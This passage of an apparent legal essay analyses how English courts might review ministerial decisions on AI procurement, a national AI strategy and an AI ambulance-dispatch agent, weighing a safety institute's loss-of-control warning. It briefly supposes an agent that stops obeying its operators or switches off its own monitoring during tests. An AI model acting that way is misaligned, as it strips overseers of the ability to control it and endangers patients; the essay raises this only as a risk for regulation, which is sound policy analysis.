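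A claimant would do better to ask for something ministers can do without legislation. The government buys AI systems, so a campaign group could ask it to buy only models that the Institute has tested. If the minister refused, the group could challenge that decision. The reasons for refusing would have to be rational, but the minister could probably defend it by pointing to cost or delay. If the group won, the minister would usually only have to reconsider the request, and the ruling would not affect models the government never buys.

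### The strategy

The second decision is the hardest to predict. The government would argue that a broad strategy leaves a minister great freedom. In the aviation case, a single day's exchange with analysts was enough to justify publishing a strategy without a cost-benefit analysis. The Institute has no statutory role in AI policy, so the minister would not need cogent reasons to disagree with it. Mondaq reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, also told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the challenges AI poses were not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

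The claimant would answer that the Commissioner was talking about privacy and data protection, which has little bearing on whether anyone can stop an AI system that escapes control. More importantly, "sufficient" is a factual claim. When the Lord Chancellor justified larger legal aid contracts as more sustainable, the court expected evidence that they would be. The AI minister would similarly need some reason to think that 13 regulators could manage a danger that none of them can act on before a model's release. A parliamentary committee had told the government in September that the regulators lacked this power.

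Both sides would then argue about the Institute's letter. The government could cite *Keep Chiswell Green* to say that the letter was not a "gamechanger" because, like the green belt study in that case, it dealt with a different question. The directors were assessing the technology, while the strategy was about who should regulate it. The directors had also admitted they were highly uncertain.

The claimant has the better argument if the minister ignored the letter. A warning that people may lose the ability to control AI systems bears directly on whether regulators with no power over the release of those systems are enough. The uncertainty might justify giving the warning little weight, but it doesn't justify ignoring it, particularly after the Prime Minister read it to MPs and called the danger huge. A minister who considered the letter and explained why existing regulators were enough for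 now would probably win.

He could make the strategy much safer from legal challenge by asking each regulator what it could do if a model began acting outside its developer's control, and whether it had the staff to do it. That would take a few weeks. If most said they could do nothing, he could not rationally claim that the existing regulators were sufficient. He could still decide against a new one because he preferred to wait for an international agreement.

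Careful drafting would also protect Narayan. His actual statement, that most AI systems should be regulated where people use them, is mainly an opinion about policy and allows for the few systems that might need something else, so a court would have little to check. Ministers therefore have an incentive to make vaguer claims, which are safer in court but leave the public less informed about whether anyone can deal with the danger.

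### The ambulances

The third decision gives claimants their best chance, because the minister is exercising a power and people could die if the system fails. Parliament has also made some inquiries compulsory. Under the equality duty, the department would have to find out whether the system sends help more slowly to some groups, for instance because it misunderstands callers with strong accents. After *Bridges*, the department could not rely on the seller's assurances alone. Data protection law would almost certainly require a written assessment of the risks to patients before the system started using their records.

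No statute requires the Health Secretary to consider whether the agent might stop obeying its operators or be taken over by an attacker, but the government's own warnings make those risks very hard to overlook. In November the National Cyber Security Centre advised Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). Later that month an attack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. The Cabinet Office had already warned that a major incident involving AI agents could spread faster and more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle. A court would probably rule against a Health Secretary who never asked what would happen if the agent failed.

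The case is closer if the minister asks and gets an incomplete answer. Suppose the Institute tests the agent for two weeks and finds a way to make it ignore its instructions. The company fixes the fault, but the Institute wants three more months to look for others. The department expects the agent to save 200 lives a year by getting ambulances to patients sooner, so the delay would mean about 50 more deaths.

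The minister could rationally refuse to wait, but only after comparing those 50 lives with what the tests might prevent. If they would cut the chance of a failure that kills 5,000 people from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, they would be worth:

$$(0.02 - 0.005) \times 5{,}000 = 75 \text{ expected lives}$$

On those figures she ought to wait. If the tests would cut the chance only from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent, they would save 25 lives on average, and she ought to go ahead. Nobody will know these numbers precisely, and a court would not choose between them. It would look at whether the briefing explained why the Institute wanted more time. If the briefing mentioned only the 200 lives, the court could well find the decision unlawful. If it described both dangers fairly and she chose to go ahead, the claimant would probably lose, even if most experts would have waited. She might also start in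 one region, which would save fewer lives at first but limit the damage from a fault.

Article 2 is more relevant here than to the other decisions. The Strasbourg court requires states to regulate health care to protect patients' lives, and a known defect throughout an emergency service could breach that duty, though a single wrong dispatch normally would not. The English judges' caution in the care-homes case also suggests that a claimant would struggle to establish an operational duty to everyone who might call an ambulance.

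### How small changes of fact alter the answers

The Institute's letter has changed the likely result of a challenge to the strategy. If the minister had published the strategy on 27 November, a court would have judged him on what he knew or should have known at that date. The claimant would have had to rely on older material, such as the *International AI Safety Report* and the committee's findings, which he could more easily have described as part of a general debate.

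The directors sent the letter to Burnham, not to the AI minister or the Health Secretary, and courts do not assume that one minister knows what another has read. But after Burnham published it, officials would have little excuse for leaving it out of a briefing on the same subject. If they did leave it out, the case would look much like *Peko-Wallsend*, in which officials kept the mining company's letters from the minister.

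A more specific warning would matter more to the ambulance decision. The letter is about where AI development is heading, and a minister could reasonably think it has little bearing on one dispatch system. If the Institute wrote that this agent had switched off its own monitoring during tests, she would need a good answer before approving it. The warning would also strengthen a claim under Article 2, because the state would know about a particular defect in a particular service, as the Turkish authorities did in Istanbul.

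Parliament could change the position with a single clause, for example one requiring the AI minister to answer any written warning from the Institute within 60 days and to give reasons for rejecting its advice. A claimant could go to court if the minister missed the deadline, as ClientEarth did over air pollution, and a judge could quash an answer that ignored the main point of the warning. Ministers would still be free not to introduce a bill, but they would have to explain in public why they thought the Institute was wrong or why something else mattered more, and a court could check any factual claim in the explanation. This would give the Institute a position much like the Climate Change Committee's when ministers set a carbon budget. However, a minister who disliked the warnings could appoint directors less likely to send them, unless the clause also protected the directors' independence.

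The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could help in a similar way if ministers add loss of control to the risks that operators and regulators must deal with. A regulator that ignored loss of control would then be failing to consider something the law required it to consider. Much would depend on which services the bill covers. 10 Downing Street lists health, energy and water among them, but promises only an amendment committing ministers to review whether to include government services. The new rules might therefore not apply if a minister used the same AI agent to pay benefits instead of sending ambulances, even though the recent attack was on the department that pays benefits.
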